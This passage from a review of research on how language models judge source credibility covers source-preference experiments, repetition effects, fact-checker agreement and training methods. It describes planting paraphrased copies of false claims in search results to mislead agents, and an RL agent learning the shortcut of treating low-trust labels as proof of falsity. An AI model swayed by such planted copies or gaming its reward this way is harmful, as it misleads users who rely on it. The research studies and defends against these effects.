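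The combined ranking stayed the same when the researchers reworded the instructions or changed the answer labels. It also held in 11 models when they added the option "Can't be answered", which would have been a sensible reply to two unlabelled tables. Most models rarely chose this option, and two of the three OLMo 2 models gave it a probability of 0.2%.

A consistent ranking can include weak preferences. Gemma 3 4B preferred government sources to unlabelled tables by about 30 points, but preferred them to social media users by only about 3.

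Models also favoured newspapers with a higher circulation and social media users with more followers. To check that the models were not just favouring larger numbers, Schuster and colleagues relabelled the circulation figures as article IDs, and the preference disappeared. Personal details mattered less, though most models slightly favoured women, older people and people with academic titles. Some studies have found that human readers consider men more credible, so the models' preferences do not simply copy human ones.

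### One user repeating a claim

Repetition can outweigh these preferences. Schuster and colleagues paired a government table with a conflicting claim from social media and presented that claim in three ways.

| Social media claim | Average change in preference | Side the models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| One table, attributed to two users | 6.2 points | Government |
| Two identical tables, from two users | 33.9 points | Social media |
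| Two identical tables, from the same user | 30.0 points | Social media |

The earlier reasoning about independent witnesses implies that a claim gains some evidence when a second user agrees but none when the same user repeats it, and that it should not matter whether two users share a table or have separate ones. However, the models' choices depended mostly on the number of tables. They changed almost as much when one user supplied both copies of a claim as when two users agreed.

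The models also preferred an unlabelled table to a labelled one if the unlabelled table appeared twice. Schuster and colleagues then told the models to assess the credibility of each source and not to let repetition influence their choice. This weakened the effect, but in most cases did not restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning was more effective in the one small model they tried it on.

They compare the effect to the illusory truth effect, in which people rate a statement as more accurate if they have seen it before. The model also behaves like the learner that only counts claims, although here the repetition is in the prompt and not in the training text. A search assistant that retrieves five copies of a press release could be swayed by the repetition even if its model normally prefers better sources.

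### Real journals, shops and newspapers

Khan and colleagues tested 12 models from six developers using the names of real publishers and retailers, since invented names cannot show what a model has learned about real ones. They attached the names to news stories, research papers and products with equivalent content. The models' preferences depended on the subject. When the models recommended papers for a seminar, a paper labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of its comparisons if it was about health, but only 19% if it was about computer vision. The electronics retailer Best Buy won 97% of comparisons for electronics and 51% for groceries.

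Trusting a medical journal more on medicine is sensible, but the models may have done so only because the journal's name matched the subject. An earlier study, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024), found that relevance strongly influenced models' choices. The researchers gave models pairs of real web passages with opposite answers to questions such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer, then measured how often a model's answer agreed with each passage.

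Adding a line that said the passage was about the question made models side with it substantially more often. Adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral had little effect, or made the passage less persuasive. Wan and colleagues left out web addresses, so they did not measure source preference, and the models they tested are now old. Still, their result suggests that the medical journal may also have done poorly on computer vision because its name made the paper look off topic.

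Relevance explains the results for news less easily, because most outlets cover the same subjects. Khan and colleagues took 3,855 events from AllSides, a site that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles about the same event, and asked models to choose one article for each. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names, the choices shifted with the names, and models could choose a right-leaning article if it carried a left-leaning or centrist outlet's name.

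Telling the models not to favour any source did little to reduce the preference, and sometimes increased it. But models do follow instructions to focus on something else. When choosing between sellers on Amazon, GPT-4.1 Nano picked the cheapest 48.4% of the time without guidance and 70% when told to prioritise price.

Preferences also depend on how a source's name is written. GPT-4.1 Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons under its full name, but in only 53% under its handle on X, @apfactcheck. The model had apparently not connected the handle with the organisation's reputation. Khan and colleagues warn that a model could also make the reverse mistake and trust an impostor's account because its name imitates that of a reputable outlet.

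### Search agents and better matches

In the studies so far, the researchers chose what the models compared. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) let 12 models search the live web for products, hotels and research papers. The models included recent ones such as GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash. For each of 4,822 requests, the model received the titles, extracts and web addresses of up to ten results at a time and could select any number of them.

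Real search results differ in quality, so a higher selection rate alone would not show that a model prefers a source. The researchers used another language model, which did not see the sources, to judge which of the user's requirements each result met. They then paired results that met the same requirements but came from different sources, and rotated each list so that every result appeared in every position.

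From the choices, they estimated a rating *β* for each source, with the average source at zero. The estimate takes into account which other sources it competed against, so a site can't score well just by appearing alongside sites that models avoid. The preference score is

$$\tau = \frac{e^{\beta} - 1}{e^{\beta} + 1 + \nu e^{\beta/2}}$$

where *ν* reflects how often the model selects both results or neither. For example, if *β* is 0.4 and *ν* is 2, the score is about 0.10, meaning that the model would select the source's results 10 percentage points more often than an average source's. The table shows the range of scores across the 12 models.

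| Request | Source | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | Walmart | +11 | +25 |
| Products | Amazon | −6 | +27 |
| Products | Reddit | −37 | −13 |
| Hotels | Booking.com | +6 | +21 |
| Hotels | Tripadvisor | −14 | +5 |
| Hotels | Reddit | −51 | −24 |
| Papers | ACL Anthology (papers on computational linguistics) | +16 | +47 |
| Papers | Medium (a blogging site) | −26 | −5 |
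| Papers | Reddit | −38 | −21 |

Every model scored Reddit well below average for all three kinds of request, which were for products, hotels and papers. The models may distrust forums, but they could also have avoided Reddit because a thread is not itself a product, hotel or paper, even if it mentions one that meets every requirement.

Song and colleagues therefore tested the effect of the name itself. When they restored the hidden names and addresses, scores rose by an average of 5.8 points for preferred sources and fell by 5.9 for avoided ones. These changes are small compared with the median scores among the most common sources, +15 for preferred sources and −18 for avoided ones. The comparison is rough because these figures cover different sets of sources, but a good part of the preference probably comes from the results themselves.

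In a more direct test, the researchers swapped the web addresses of two results and kept the text the same. For all three kinds of request, all 12 models chose a result more often when it had a preferred source's address. The increase ranged from 2.5 to 64.7 points. For GPT-5.6 Luna, it was 27 points for products, 20 for hotels and 14 for papers.

Models can also choose a result that matches the request less well when it comes from a source they prefer. The researchers looked at pairs of results in which one met one fewer requirement than the other and the model selected only one. When the worse result came from a preferred source and the better one from an avoided source, the model chose the worse result 68% of the time (the median across models and kinds of request). It did so 2% of the time when the sources were swapped, and 19% of the time when both sources were neutral.

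The 68% probably overstates the influence of the name. Song and colleagues used the same runs to label sources as preferred or avoided, so a site whose results had merits that the judge missed would count as preferred and would also tend to win these comparisons.

Some of the preference comes from models guessing at missing information. In one case, a user wanted a *Star Wars* shirt for under $50, and neither result gave a price. The model chose Walmart over eBay because of "typical Walmart pricing". When the researchers added the same suitable price to both results, the preference for the favoured source fell in all five models they tested, by 2.8 to 28.3 points.

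Telling the models that a web address has no relation to price changed the preference by at most 1.3 points, while telling them that the less favoured retailer was usually cheap reduced it by 7.4 to 22.5 points. As with the news articles and Amazon sellers, giving models other information worked better than telling them to ignore the source.

Relying on the source is sometimes reasonable. Among the most common sources, those whose results met more requirements on average also tended to have higher preference scores, with correlations between 0.60 and 0.78. In Goldman's terms, a source's good track record is reasonable evidence about a price that the page does not give, but a poor reason to pass over a result that visibly meets more of the user's requirements.

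These preferences do not seem to be weaker in newer models. Among three Qwen models with about 30 billion parameters each, the average size of the score across the 12 most common sources was 12 points in Qwen2.5, 13 in Qwen3 and 19 in Qwen3.5. The two Llama 4 models also had stronger preferences than Llama 3.1 8B, but they are much larger.

### Asking models what they trust

When Schuster and colleagues asked models directly which sources they trusted, the answers significantly contradicted the models' choices in 38 of 195 cases. For instance, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B favoured younger people over older ones when choosing between tables, but called older people more credible when asked.

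Direct questions also make models look more alike than they are. Agreement between models, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.59 for their choices and 0.77 for their stated preferences. Models may have learned the conventional answer to a question about credibility without always applying it. Wan and colleagues found a similar gap for individual passages. Models' ratings of how convincing a passage was, on a scale from 1 to 5, correlated only weakly with how often they sided with it.

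### Agreeing with fact-checkers

In *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models*, Bashlovkina, Kuang and colleagues (2023) tested models' tendency to agree with trusted publishers when a claim is controversial or uncertain. They call this trusted source alignment, and it is closer to uptake than to source preference. Their trusted publishers were fact-checking organisations that pass a yearly review of their fairness and transparency.

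The researchers collected 20,871 claims that these organisations had checked, such as an Indian rumour that writing on a banknote makes it invalid. They asked three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model whether each claim with a clear verdict was true. Most of those claims were false, so a model could score well by always answering "no". To prevent this, they averaged the accuracy on true claims with the accuracy on false ones.

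| PaLM 2 model | Correct on true claims | Correct on false claims | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 5% | 96% | 51% |
| Medium | 67% | 77% | 72% |
| Largest | 83% | 77% | 80% |

The smallest model rejected almost every claim, and the larger ones agreed with the fact-checkers much more often. But the largest model was no better than the medium one at rejecting false claims, so its whole advantage came from accepting more true ones.

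The larger models may have agreed with the fact-checkers without deferring to them. A model could reach the same verdict because many other pages supported it, or because it had learned enough to work out the answer. Bashlovkina and colleagues deliberately did not distinguish between these explanations because they wanted to measure only agreement. Testing for deference would require claims on which the fact-checkers disagreed with most of the other text in the corpus.

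### Did the preferences come from pretraining?

The best evidence that these preferences come from pretraining is that models from different developers rank sources in similar ways. The developers wrote their own post-training data, but they all pretrained on large amounts of the same web text. Models also favor an invented source, the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights. No one could have trained them to trust it, so the preference must come from what they learned about registries in general.

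Neither argument is conclusive. Developers may hire people with similar tastes to rate answers, or train on text from one another's models, and either practice could make their models more alike. Post-training could also teach models to favor official sources in general, for instance through example answers that refer users to health authorities.

Khan and colleagues counted how often the names of news outlets appeared with the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten widely used pretraining corpora. The counts did not explain the models' rankings. Fox News had a high count but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC had lower counts but ranked high. This is evidence against the idea that models simply prefer the names they have seen most often with the phrase. Pretraining could still be the cause, because the counts include articles that accuse an outlet of abandoning journalistic standards as well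 as articles that praise it.

Comparisons of models with the same pretraining give conflicting results. In Khan and colleagues' tests, Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek's version of the same base model had markedly different preferences. Song and colleagues happened to include a similar pair, Meta's model and Tulu 3 8B, which Ai2 post-trained from the same base. Across the 12 most common sources, those two models' scores differed by an average of 2.8 points, while the next closest model to Meta's, Qwen2.5 32B, differed from it by 5.0 points.

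Both results could be right. DeepSeek's training on reasoning text may have changed the model's choices more than Ai2's post-training did. The two teams also tested different sources in different tasks. Each team tested only one pair of models, so neither result shows how much post-training usually matters.

Post-training can create a preference. Song and colleagues invented pairs of shops, such as Kelto and Varnis, and fine-tuned three models with direct preference optimisation, a common post-training method that raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. The preferred answer was always the product that better met the request. When one shop's name was on the better product in 80% of 5,000 training pairs, the models later chose that shop 70–75% of the time between equally good products. When the share was 20%, they chose it 25–29% of the time.

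The same method also changed a preference the models already had. Before this training, they chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy and AliExpress in 54–63% of comparisons between equally good products. That share fell to nearly 50% after training in which Amazon had the better product half the time, and to 18–25% after training in which it had the better product 20% of the time. Nobody had told the models to favour or avoid Amazon. A developer who rewards good answers could therefore create a source preference by accident, although Song and colleagues do not claim that existing preferences arose this way.

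### Swapping the post-training data

A method from research on cognitive biases separates the two stages better. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) trained two pretrained models, OLMo 7B and T5 11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu 2 and Flan. They repeated each combination with three random seeds, then measured 32 biases, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number in a question pulls the answer towards it.

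Models had more similar biases when they shared a pretrained model than when they shared instruction data, which suggests that the biases came more from pretraining than from the instruction data. The silhouette score, which measures how cleanly a grouping separates items and has a maximum of 1, was 0.104 when the researchers grouped the models by pretraining and 0.028 when they grouped them by instruction data. Random groupings scored 0.014. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had trained on shared datasets followed the same pattern.

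So pretraining mattered more, but even 0.104 is a weak grouping. T5 and OLMo also differ in architecture and size, so we can't attribute the difference to their training text from this experiment. Itzhak and colleagues also did not test source preferences, which may behave differently from anchoring.

Pretraining and post-training may also have a combined effect. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* examined a related behavior, in which a model defers to an opinion stated in the prompt.

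The 2026 paper reports that the pretrained model already had the mechanism and that post-training strengthened it. The ten attention heads that did most to carry the stated opinion had an average effect of 0.116 after post-training, up from 0.051 before it. If source preferences develop in the same way, they can't be attributed to pretraining or post-training alone.

### A comparison that would separate the two stages

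To find out, researchers could apply the swapping method to pretraining mixtures. They would pretrain models with the same architecture on two mixtures that differ only in their shares of, say, news and forum text, then post-train copies of each model on two instruction datasets. They would repeat everything with several random seeds and measure source preference with invented newspapers and forum users. The table shows how strongly each model prefers newspapers, in points, using invented results.

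| | Instruction data A | Instruction data B |
|---|---|---|
| More news in pretraining | 24 | 12 |
| More forum text in pretraining | 8 | 4 |

On average, the mixture changes the preference by 12 points and the instruction data changes it by 8, but these averages obscure the fact that dataset A doubles whatever preference dataset B leaves. A result like this would mean that pretraining determines which preferences a model has and post-training determines how strongly they affect its choices. If the mixture made no difference in either column, the similar rankings across developers would need another explanation.

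The models would have to be large enough to have clear preferences. Khan and colleagues found weak preferences in the smallest Llama and Qwen models, which have 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Most of the mixture experiments described earlier used models of about that size. The smallest model Schuster and colleagues tested had 3 billion parameters. Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining the same model on different corpora but rejected the idea as too expensive.

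An easier first step would be to test one model before and after post-training. Schuster and colleagues' method needs only the probabilities of the answers "A" and "B", so it should work on a pretrained model that can't hold a conversation. Ai2 has released OLMo 2 in both forms, and three of the 13 models in their study were post-trained versions of it. If the pretrained versions ranked government, newspapers and individuals in the same order as the post-trained ones, the ranking must have come from pretraining, though we still wouldn't know which part of the mixture produced it.

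## Whether explicit credibility reasoning can be trained

A model may rate one source as more credible and then side with another, as several did in tests by Schuster and colleagues. Credibility reasoning would connect the rating to the choice, because the model would consider who is making a claim and how reliable they are before accepting it. Researchers have tried to get this behaviour from pretrained models with warnings, labels, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Almost all of their experiments use documents in the prompt, so they test how a model judges those documents, and only indirectly what it absorbed in pretraining.

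### Models without special training

*The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) measures how well models handle unreliable documents when prompted to ignore them. GPT-4o wrote the test documents, which describe fictional government agencies, crimes and disasters in the styles of seven sources, ranging from Encyclopedia Britannica and the *New York Times* to 4chan, fan fiction and unattributed conspiracy texts. In one pair, an encyclopedia article gives an institute's annual budget as $11 billion, while a character in a short story recalls it as $9.5 billion.

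The test has three tasks. In the first, only an untrustworthy document answers the question, and the model should say it doesn't know. In the second, a trustworthy and an untrustworthy document disagree, and the model should give the answer from the trustworthy one. In the third, the model should write a summary that leaves out a fact found only in the untrustworthy document. The table shows error rates with 4chan as the untrustworthy source and Britannica as the trustworthy one.

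| Task | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore 4chan | 90.5% | 99.5% | 37.3% | 95.8% | 99.2% |
| Choose Britannica over 4chan | 18.3% | 10.3% | 2.7% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Summarise without 4chan's fact | 45.7% | 19.7% | 6.7% | 23.7% | 40.7% |

The last three models reason in writing before they answer. Ahdritz and Kleiman conclude that reasoning models do much better on all three tasks, but these figures clearly support that only for the task with conflicting answers. On the other two tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only reasoning model that did much better than GPT-4o, and o3 did worse than GPT-4o at summarising.

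All the models could identify the better sources when asked, but they had trouble acting on that judgement. In one case, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction is creative writing and that it should use the story only if another source backed it up. No other source did, yet its summary named a grant programme from the story. These models are more than a year old, and their successors may well score better.

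*From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) tested whether a model's confidence follows the reliability of its evidence. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o answered science questions using supplied evidence that contained the right answer. Both models stated higher confidence when the evidence came from an authoritative source than when it came from an anonymous post, but their answers were more accurate with the anonymous post.

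When Kim and colleagues added sentences contradicting half of the evidence, GPT-4o's stated confidence fell only from 98.6% to 97.7%. They suggest that models handle bad evidence poorly because pretraining text is mostly well justified. They did not test this explanation, and it seems doubtful because so much of the web is forums and comment sections.

### Labels and background information

If a model doesn't act on its own judgment of a source, a developer can put a judgment in the prompt. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, found that ready-made models made little use of credibility labels, so they trained models to use them. They collected about 15,000 questions with documents labelled high, medium or low. GPT-3.5 saw each question, the documents and the correct answer, and wrote an explanation that referred to the labels. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama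 2 and Mistral models to reproduce the explanations, with the loss

$$L = -\sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x, (c_1, d_1), \dots, (c_n, d_n), y_{<i})$$

where *x* is the question, each *d* is a document, each *c* is its label, and the *y*s are the tokens of the explanation. This is the ordinary training loss with labels added to the prompt.

One test used news quiz questions, and three-quarters of the articles supplied with them were fakes written by language models. The fakes had low credibility labels. The table shows how often Llama 2 7B answered correctly.

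| Training | Labels in the prompt | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 17.9% |
| None | Yes | 21.3% |
| Same questions, without labels or explanations | Yes | 38.3% |
| With labels and explanations | Yes | 44.2% |

Most of the improvement came from practice at answering questions from documents, and only about 6 points came from learning to use the labels. The labels helped more on questions about recent events, where they raised the score from 58.9% to 82.6%.

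The training labels came from a search tool's estimate of how well each document matched the question, which isn't credibility in the usual sense. In the tests, Pan and colleagues also scored each document on its age and source, and used the lowest score as its label. A relevant article from a good newspaper could therefore get a low label just for being old. The method still worked because the model had learned to follow the labels whatever they stood for.

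A fuller description of the publisher might give a model more to reason about. For *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), Ge, Wu and colleagues built a dataset, CONFACT, from 611 claims for which Google returned conflicting pages. One claim was that the footballer Paul Pogba had quit the French national team over remarks by President Macron. An Iranian news agency reported this, but the BBC reported that Pogba called it "total fake". The researchers gave three open models descriptions of the publishers' bias, factual accuracy and other traits, taken from Media Bias/Fact Check.

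Accuracy is a poor measure here because 486 of the 611 claims are false, so a model that always answered "no" would score 79.5%. Ge and colleagues also report the macro-F1 score, which gives true and false claims equal weight. When the models answered directly, the descriptions raised this score from 66.1 to 68.0 for Llama 3.1 and from 70.8 to 73.1 for Mistral. When the models reasoned step by step, the score rose from 71.5 to 73.9 for Mistral but did not improve for Llama.

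Using credibility scores earlier, to choose which passages the model would see, lowered Llama's macro-F1 from 66.1 to about 63, probably because the most credible publisher often doesn't have the most useful evidence. Pan and colleagues likewise got better results from keeping documents with low credibility labels than from discarding them.

### Five newspapers and one report

Even a correct rating of every publisher would not show whether they had all copied the same text. *LaunderBench* (2026) uses legal terms to distinguish testimony, a report from a source that established the fact directly, from hearsay, a report that passed through someone who did not.

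Suppose a user asks whether MSG causes headaches, and a search finds five newspaper articles that say it does and a medical page that says it doesn't. The articles all quote the same researcher, give the same number of participants and appeared within a day of a news agency's report. Suppose that this kind of news agency report is right 65% of the time and the medical page 80% of the time, and that the model initially treats both answers as equally likely.

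If five reporters had investigated independently, each article would multiply the odds that MSG causes headaches by 65/35, or 1.86. Together they would make the odds 22 to 1. The medical page's odds of 4 to 1 against would reduce this to 22 to 4, a probability of 85%. But if the five articles are copies, they count as one report, and the odds are 1.86 to 4, a probability of 32%. To reach the right probability, the model has to detect the shared details, infer that the articles have a common origin and count the report once.

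The calculation is harder if the newspapers did some work of their own. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated what three agreeing reports from one source are worth when each is right 65% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, they are worth three independent reports. They are worth 1.7 if the correlation between their being right is 0.3, 1.27 if it is 0.6, and one only if they are exact copies.

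*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested whether models accepted false claims about invented people. The models saw the claims either in one report or in identical copies from different outlets. Because the people were invented, the reports were the models' only evidence. The table shows how many of the 80 claims each model accepted as true.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Five copies | Three copies, with a note that they are one wire story |
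|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 55% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 78% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 86% | 0% |

The two smaller models were far more likely to accept a claim when they were shown copies, and the note made no significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrected in response to the note. It accepted about 64% of the claims when shown only one report, and it would have accepted about the same share with the note if it had counted the copies as one report, but it accepted none.

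Removing copies before the model sees them may work better than warning it. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into 15,084 real news articles, used software to detect copies, and showed the model one report from each group. This cut phi4's acceptance of false claims spread through near-identical copies from around 60% to 9%, and lowered its acceptance of true claims by 2.4 percentage points. Phi4 still accepted 34% of the false claims when a language model had rewritten the copies and added invented details. The software also recognised only 17% of cases where real journalists had reworked someone else's report.

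Schuster and colleagues trained the model instead. They started with two copies of Gemma 3 4B, a fixed "teacher" and a "student" whose parameters could change. In each of 1,500 examples, the teacher saw two conflicting tables once each. The student saw the same prompt, *U*, and also a version, *R*, in which one of the tables appeared twice. The loss was

$$L = 0.2\,D\big(\text{teacher}(U), \text{student}(U)\big) + 0.8\,D\big(\text{teacher}(U), \text{student}(R)\big)$$

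where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of answer probabilities differ. The first term keeps the student's original source preferences. The second makes it answer as if the repeated table had appeared once.

The training examples came only from newspapers and individual people. Schuster and colleagues tested the student model on government sources and social media users, and added an instruction to consider credibility.

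| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for government over no source | 29.6 points | 21.5 points |
| Change in that preference when the other table is repeated | 45.9 points | 9.6 points |
| Preference for government over social media | 3.4 points | 9.1 points |
| Change in that preference when the other table is repeated | 33.2 points | 7.2 points |

After training, the effect of repetition was 78–79% smaller. The preference for government sources over no source fell to 72.5% of its original size, while the preference for government sources over social media nearly tripled. Repetition no longer reversed either preference.

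This is good evidence that training against repetition can extend to new kinds of source, but the test used exact copies. Different newspapers seldom print identical articles, and Schuster and colleagues do not know whether the method would work on more realistic text. The method also teaches the student to keep the teacher's source preferences, including mistaken ones.

### Rewarding a search for the original evidence

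A model that searches the web can look for the evidence behind a claim, but it may not do so. *DRNoise* (2026) reports that research agents do not consistently check an answer against the underlying records when one plausible document states it directly.

Yang, Zeng and Li (2026), in *EchoSpec*, used reinforcement learning to change this. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, and training makes the attempts that earned higher rewards more likely. Their agents answered questions by searching Wikipedia up to four times. The researchers added paraphrased copies of a false claim, which they call echoes, and left the passage with the real answer in place. Eight echoes made Qwen2.5 7B switch to the false claim on 59% of the questions it had answered correctly before.

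The echoes worked mainly by filling the top search results, so the agent stopped searching before it found the real evidence. Across three versions of the model, agents that never found the original passage switched to the false answer 70–85% of the time, compared with 25–34% for agents that found it.

Yang and colleagues first had a larger model demonstrate how to search past the echoes, with hints about where the evidence was. They fine-tuned the smaller model on the successful demonstrations, without the hints. It then practised with these rewards:

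| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct answer, original passage found | 1 |
| Declines to answer after the researchers have deleted the evidence | 1 |
| Correct answer, original passage not found | 0.25 |
| Declines to answer although the evidence exists | 0 |
| Wrong answer | −0.1 |

A separate bonus rewarded the model for finding the original passage and the pages leading to it, whatever it answered.

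The penalty for a wrong answer determines when guessing is worthwhile. If the model has found the passage and its answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected reward is *p* − 0.1(1 − *p*), which is positive whenever *p* is above about 9%. That threshold is very lenient, and a penalty of 1 would raise it to 50%, which would suit a medical question better.

After training, eight echoes changed 29% of the model's previously correct answers, about half as many as before. The model found the original passage in 26% of cases, up from 7%, but it still answered only 17% of questions correctly when there were eight echoes. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct answers, had made the model slightly worse, with 68% of its answers changing.

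It is less clear that rewarding the model for finding evidence caused the improvement. When Yang and colleagues gave full reward to correct answers whether or not the model had found the original passage, its resistance to false echoes was about the same. Removing the demonstrations had a much larger effect, with the model accepting the echoes 69% of the time. With demonstrations that the small model had produced itself, it did so 52% of the time. So the model seems to have learned a good deal by imitating a larger one, although the later practice also helped.

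*SOAR* (2026) rewards a search agent for keeping its claims consistent with the evidence it found, but leaves conflicts between websites to future research.

### Who supplies the labels

Whoever rates the sources may be wrong. Ge and colleagues asked people to rate the sources in their dataset. Media Bias/Fact Check had flagged 30% of the misleading sources as unreliable, and the raters considered about 70% of those trustworthy. Expert ratings are presumably better, but they cover only some publishers and can reflect the experts' own views. Schuster and colleagues point out that no ranking of sources is right in every context. Interest groups can capture institutions, and members of marginalised groups may know more about their own situation than an official source.

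Methods that don't use publisher ratings still depend on someone's judgment. Yang and colleagues treated a Wikipedia passage as the correct answer to each question, so an agent trained on their rewards learns to defer to Wikipedia.

*CrEst* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids human labels by estimating a document's credibility from how well it agrees with the other documents the model has retrieved. This method is related to truth discovery and has the same weakness. Documents copied from a single source, such as five copies of a news agency's report, can score as credible because they agree with one another.

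Developers already make judgments about the credibility of sources when they choose filters and data mixtures. Users rarely see those judgments, but they can inspect a credibility label in the prompt. A user who distrusts one organisation's ratings could replace them with another's and check which answers change, without retraining the model. The labels may still be inaccurate, but their errors are easier to find than a bias that a quality filter introduced during pretraining.

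### Weighing reasons or obeying a label

A model could score well on many of these tests by believing whichever source has the highest trust label. Su, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, tested for this by swapping "high trust" and "low trust" labels while keeping the evidence and the sources' names the same. They say labels should affect how confident a model is and whether it looks for more evidence, but not its verdict.

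Swapping the labels almost always moved the models' confidence and requests for further searches in the right direction, but it also changed 4–23% of confident verdicts from Qwen3 models, and up to half of those from a model that other researchers had trained for fact-checking. In one example, two pages from the US immigration agency ICE supported a claim that the agency had removed thousands of gang members. When the labels on both pages changed from high to low, the model's verdict went from "supported" to "not enough information".

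Reinforcement learning made the larger Qwen3 model more dependent on labels. In the main test, the share of confident verdicts that changed rose from 10.5% to 15.0%. Labels were not part of the reward, but every training claim with a low-trust source was false, so the model could earn rewards by treating a low-trust label as a sign that the claim was false. Su and colleagues then trained models on each claim twice, with the labels swapped and the correct verdict unchanged. This reduced the share of changed verdicts from 8.9% to 7.8% in the smaller model and had no detectable effect in the larger one.

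Some changed verdicts are reasonable. Most were switches to or from "not enough information", and a model can reasonably decline to rely on two untrustworthy pages. If the model already doubts a claim, weighing sources by reliability can also explain a switch from "supported" to "refuted" when all the high labels become low, although Su and colleagues argue that it cannot. For example, if the model gives the claim a 20% probability, a supporting source that is right 90% of the time raises this to 69%, but one that is right 60% of the time raises it only to 27%.

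The best evidence that models can do more than follow instructions comes from Shao and colleagues, who told recent models how reliable each report was and how closely reports from the same source were related. This let the researchers calculate the correct probability and compare it with the models' answers. They also tried telling the models to count each source once, which is bad advice when reports from one source have unrelated errors. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the advice in all 744 such cases, and their answers worsened by almost exactly as much as a perfect reasoner's would have, so their answers must have been nearly perfect without it.

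So these models could weigh evidence correctly, but they stopped when instructed to. The test also supplied the facts that are hardest to obtain in practice, including which reports shared a source, whereas a model reading five newspapers would have to work that out.

### What pretraining has already fixed

Reasoning about documents may also come too late, because a model reads them with beliefs it formed in pretraining. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models adopt a source's errors more often when they already find the wrong answer plausible. If forum posts have taught a model that MSG causes headaches, it may be too quick to believe the five newspapers.

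Metales and colleagues measured how strongly such beliefs resist new reports. With three copies of a report, phi4 accepted 90% of false claims about invented people but only 24% of false claims about facts it already knew. It also accepted only 20% of true updates to known facts, so its existing knowledge made it resist true updates and false claims about equally, rather than helping it judge which to believe.

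Documents can change a model's answer without changing what it learned. On subjects where the model learned little in pretraining, they can determine the answer almost alone, as happened with the invented people. Even on familiar subjects, better evidence sometimes changes the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 6% of the true updates without a report, 11% with three copies of one report, and 41% with three differently worded reports. But none of this helps when the assistant answers without searching, because it then has no documents to reason about.

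Credibility reasoning could also take place before training. Metales and colleagues designed their filter for models that keep learning from the news. A second model judges each claim before the first one learns it. Judging every document in a pretraining corpus would take far more compute, but developers already run quality classifiers over whole corpora, and a classifier could learn to detect copies or unsupported claims. Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest training models with web addresses attached to documents, but they did not test whether this would improve scores on their benchmark.

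### How the methods compare with Goldman's criteria

Each method covers only some of Goldman's five kinds of evidence: arguments, agreement, appraisals, interests and track record.

| Method | What the model learns or receives | Goldman's criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on labelled documents | Learns to favour documents with high labels | Appraisals |
| Descriptions of publishers | Receives a summary of bias and accuracy | Appraisals, interests, track record |
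| Fine-tuning against repetition | Learns not to treat a repeated table as further support | Agreement |
| Removing copies | Receives one report from each group | Agreement |
| Rewards for finding the original passage | Learns to look behind repeated claims | Agreement, and partly arguments |
| Training with swapped labels | Learns to rely less on labels for its verdict | Limits on appraisals |

Descriptions of publishers cover the most criteria, but the model doesn't learn to apply them because someone else has already judged the publisher's record. Searching for the original passage comes closest of any method to examining arguments. It teaches the model to find evidence, but not to notice when only one of two experts has answered every objection.

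None of the methods trains a model to work out a source's reliability from its track record, which is perhaps the best evidence on Goldman's list. The experiments with invented tags suggest that models could learn this, at least for claims in the prompt. A developer could extend them by showing a model each source's past claims and whether they turned out to be true, with no rating attached, and rewarding it for assigning accurate probabilities to new claims. The sources and their records would have to change from one example to the next so that the model couldn't just memorise which names to trust.
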